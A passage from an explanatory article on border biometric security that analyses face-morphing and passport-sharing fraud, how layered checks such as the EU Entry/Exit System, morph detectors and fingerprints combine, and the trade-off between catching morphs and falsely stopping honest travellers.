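The EU's Entry/Exit System stores a face image and fingerprints collected independently of the passport's issuer. Border staff or a machine record them on a visitor's first trip, and on later trips the system can compare the visitor with that record as well as with the passport.

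This makes it much harder for two people to share a passport. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, strangers A and B each scored 0.71 against their morph. If A crosses the border first, the system stores a live photo of A. When B arrives with the same passport, B still scores 0.71 against the chip photo but 0 against the stored photo of A.

Recent live photos also reduce the problem of ageing. In the earlier table of invented scores, the traveller scored 0.88 against a one-year-old photo and 0.58 against a nine-year-old one. The gate could therefore use a threshold of 0.65 for someone who visited last year. This would stop the sibling who scored 0.54 without refusing an honest holder whose passport is about to expire.

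But the stored photo shows only who crossed first. If the impostor crossed first and the helper stayed at home, the impostor will match the record on every later trip, and a later crossing by the helper will look suspicious. The system also does not register EU citizens, so it would not have helped against the Slovenian passports. It works best for linking a returning face or fingerprint to an earlier name, as the 108 Belgian matches showed.

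### How the layers add up

Suppose that, out of 1,000 morphs, 900 pass a gate's face comparison and 280 go undetected by a morph detector. The number that do both depends on how often the two checks fail on the same morphs.

If the failures are independent, the detector misses 28% of the 900, and 252 morphs get through, or about 25%. If every morph that escapes the detector also passes the face comparison, all 280 get through, or 28%. In general, when two checks let through shares *a* and *b* of the attacks, the share that passes both is between *a* + *b* − 1 and the smaller of *a* and *b*. Here the lower limit is 18%, but only if the detector misses all 100 morphs that the face comparison stops. That is unlikely at a gate, because a differential detector usually works from the same kind of embeddings as the face comparison, so a morph very close to the traveller's face will tend to pass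 both.

The gap between 25% and 28% is small only because the face comparison stops so few morphs. Correlated failures weaken strong defences far more. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they always failed together. This is why a fingerprint check adds more than a second face recogniser. An old photo or a close resemblance can make both recognisers fail, but it doesn't affect a fingerprint check. Attackers may also look for one trick that passes several checks at once, as researchers tried to do with a reflected face.

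Requiring travellers to pass a second check can increase false rejections. If two checks each wrongly stop 1% of honest travellers and their errors are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, which is 19,900 per million. The total would be 2% if they never stopped the same person and 1% if they always did. Correlated errors therefore reduce the number of honest travellers stopped, but they also weaken security.

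An agency can also change its rule for raising an alarm. The next table assumes two detectors that each catch 72% of morphs and flag 1% of genuine photos, with independent errors.

| Rule | Morphs caught | Genuine photos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Use one detector | 72% | 1% |
| Act if either detector flags the photo | 92% | 1.99% |
| Act only if both flag it | 52% | 0.01% |

If the two detectors tended to make the same mistakes, the results in the second and third rows would be closer to those in the first. Ngan and Grother describe something like the third rule for passport offices, which may refuse an application if the duplicate search, the comparison with earlier photos and both kinds of morph detector all point to a morph. Few honest applicants would have to come in for a new photo, but a morph that passed any one of the checks would get through.

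Ricardo Neisse of Frontex argued at the iMARS workshop that a detector whose error rates look too high can still help border guards who combine it with other signs of risk. In the earlier example of a million crossings with 100 morphs, the detector raised about 10,000 alarms, of which only one in 140 was real. Suppose half of the people with morphs and 5% of honest travellers also show another warning sign, such as an odd route. If officers investigate only the alarms that come with this second sign, they have about 536 cases, of which 36 are real, or one in 15. That workload is manageable, but 64 of the 100 morphs now get through instead of 28.

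A layer helps only against attacks that have to pass through it. The last table therefore sets out each route separately.

| Route of attack | Main defence | Strength of the evidence | Cost to honest travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morph or computed photo in a new passport | Attended capture of the photo | Strong in principle, since the applicant submits no photo; nobody has published counts of morphs before and after a change | An appointment, sometimes with a long wait or journey |
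| Morph in a passport already in use | Differential detection at the gate; fingerprints where the chip has them | Moderate for detection: about 72% caught in NIST's tests, with much poorer results on photos from working gates | About 1 in 100 stopped by the detector |
| Look-alike or twin with a genuine passport | Fingerprint or iris check | Strong in principle, but only if the gate can read the prints or irises | A few more seconds, and some false rejections |
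| Two visitors sharing one passport | Live photo and fingerprints from an earlier crossing | Moderate: early Entry/Exit System matches exposed people using several names, a related fraud | Registration on the first visit |
| Passport obtained in someone else's name | Stricter identity checks; search for duplicate faces | Weak: Swedish auditors found serious shortcomings, and the search misses new faces | More documents to produce |
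| Print, screen or mask | PAD, with an officer in view | Moderate for common fakes, weak for silicone masks and unfamiliar materials | Some false alarms, above 5% for most software in the silicone mask test |
| Printed glasses or patches | Staff who ask people to uncover their faces; a second, unrelated recogniser | Limited to small laboratory tests | Little for the first, more false rejections for the second |
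| Disguise against a face watchlist | Searching with the chip photo as well; fingerprints where the authorities hold them | Weak: sound reasoning, but no published test at a gate | More false alerts |
| Injected image in a remote application | Chip reading, device attestation and in-person follow-up | Limited: mostly official case reports and suppliers' figures | An appointment for people whose phone or passport fails the check |
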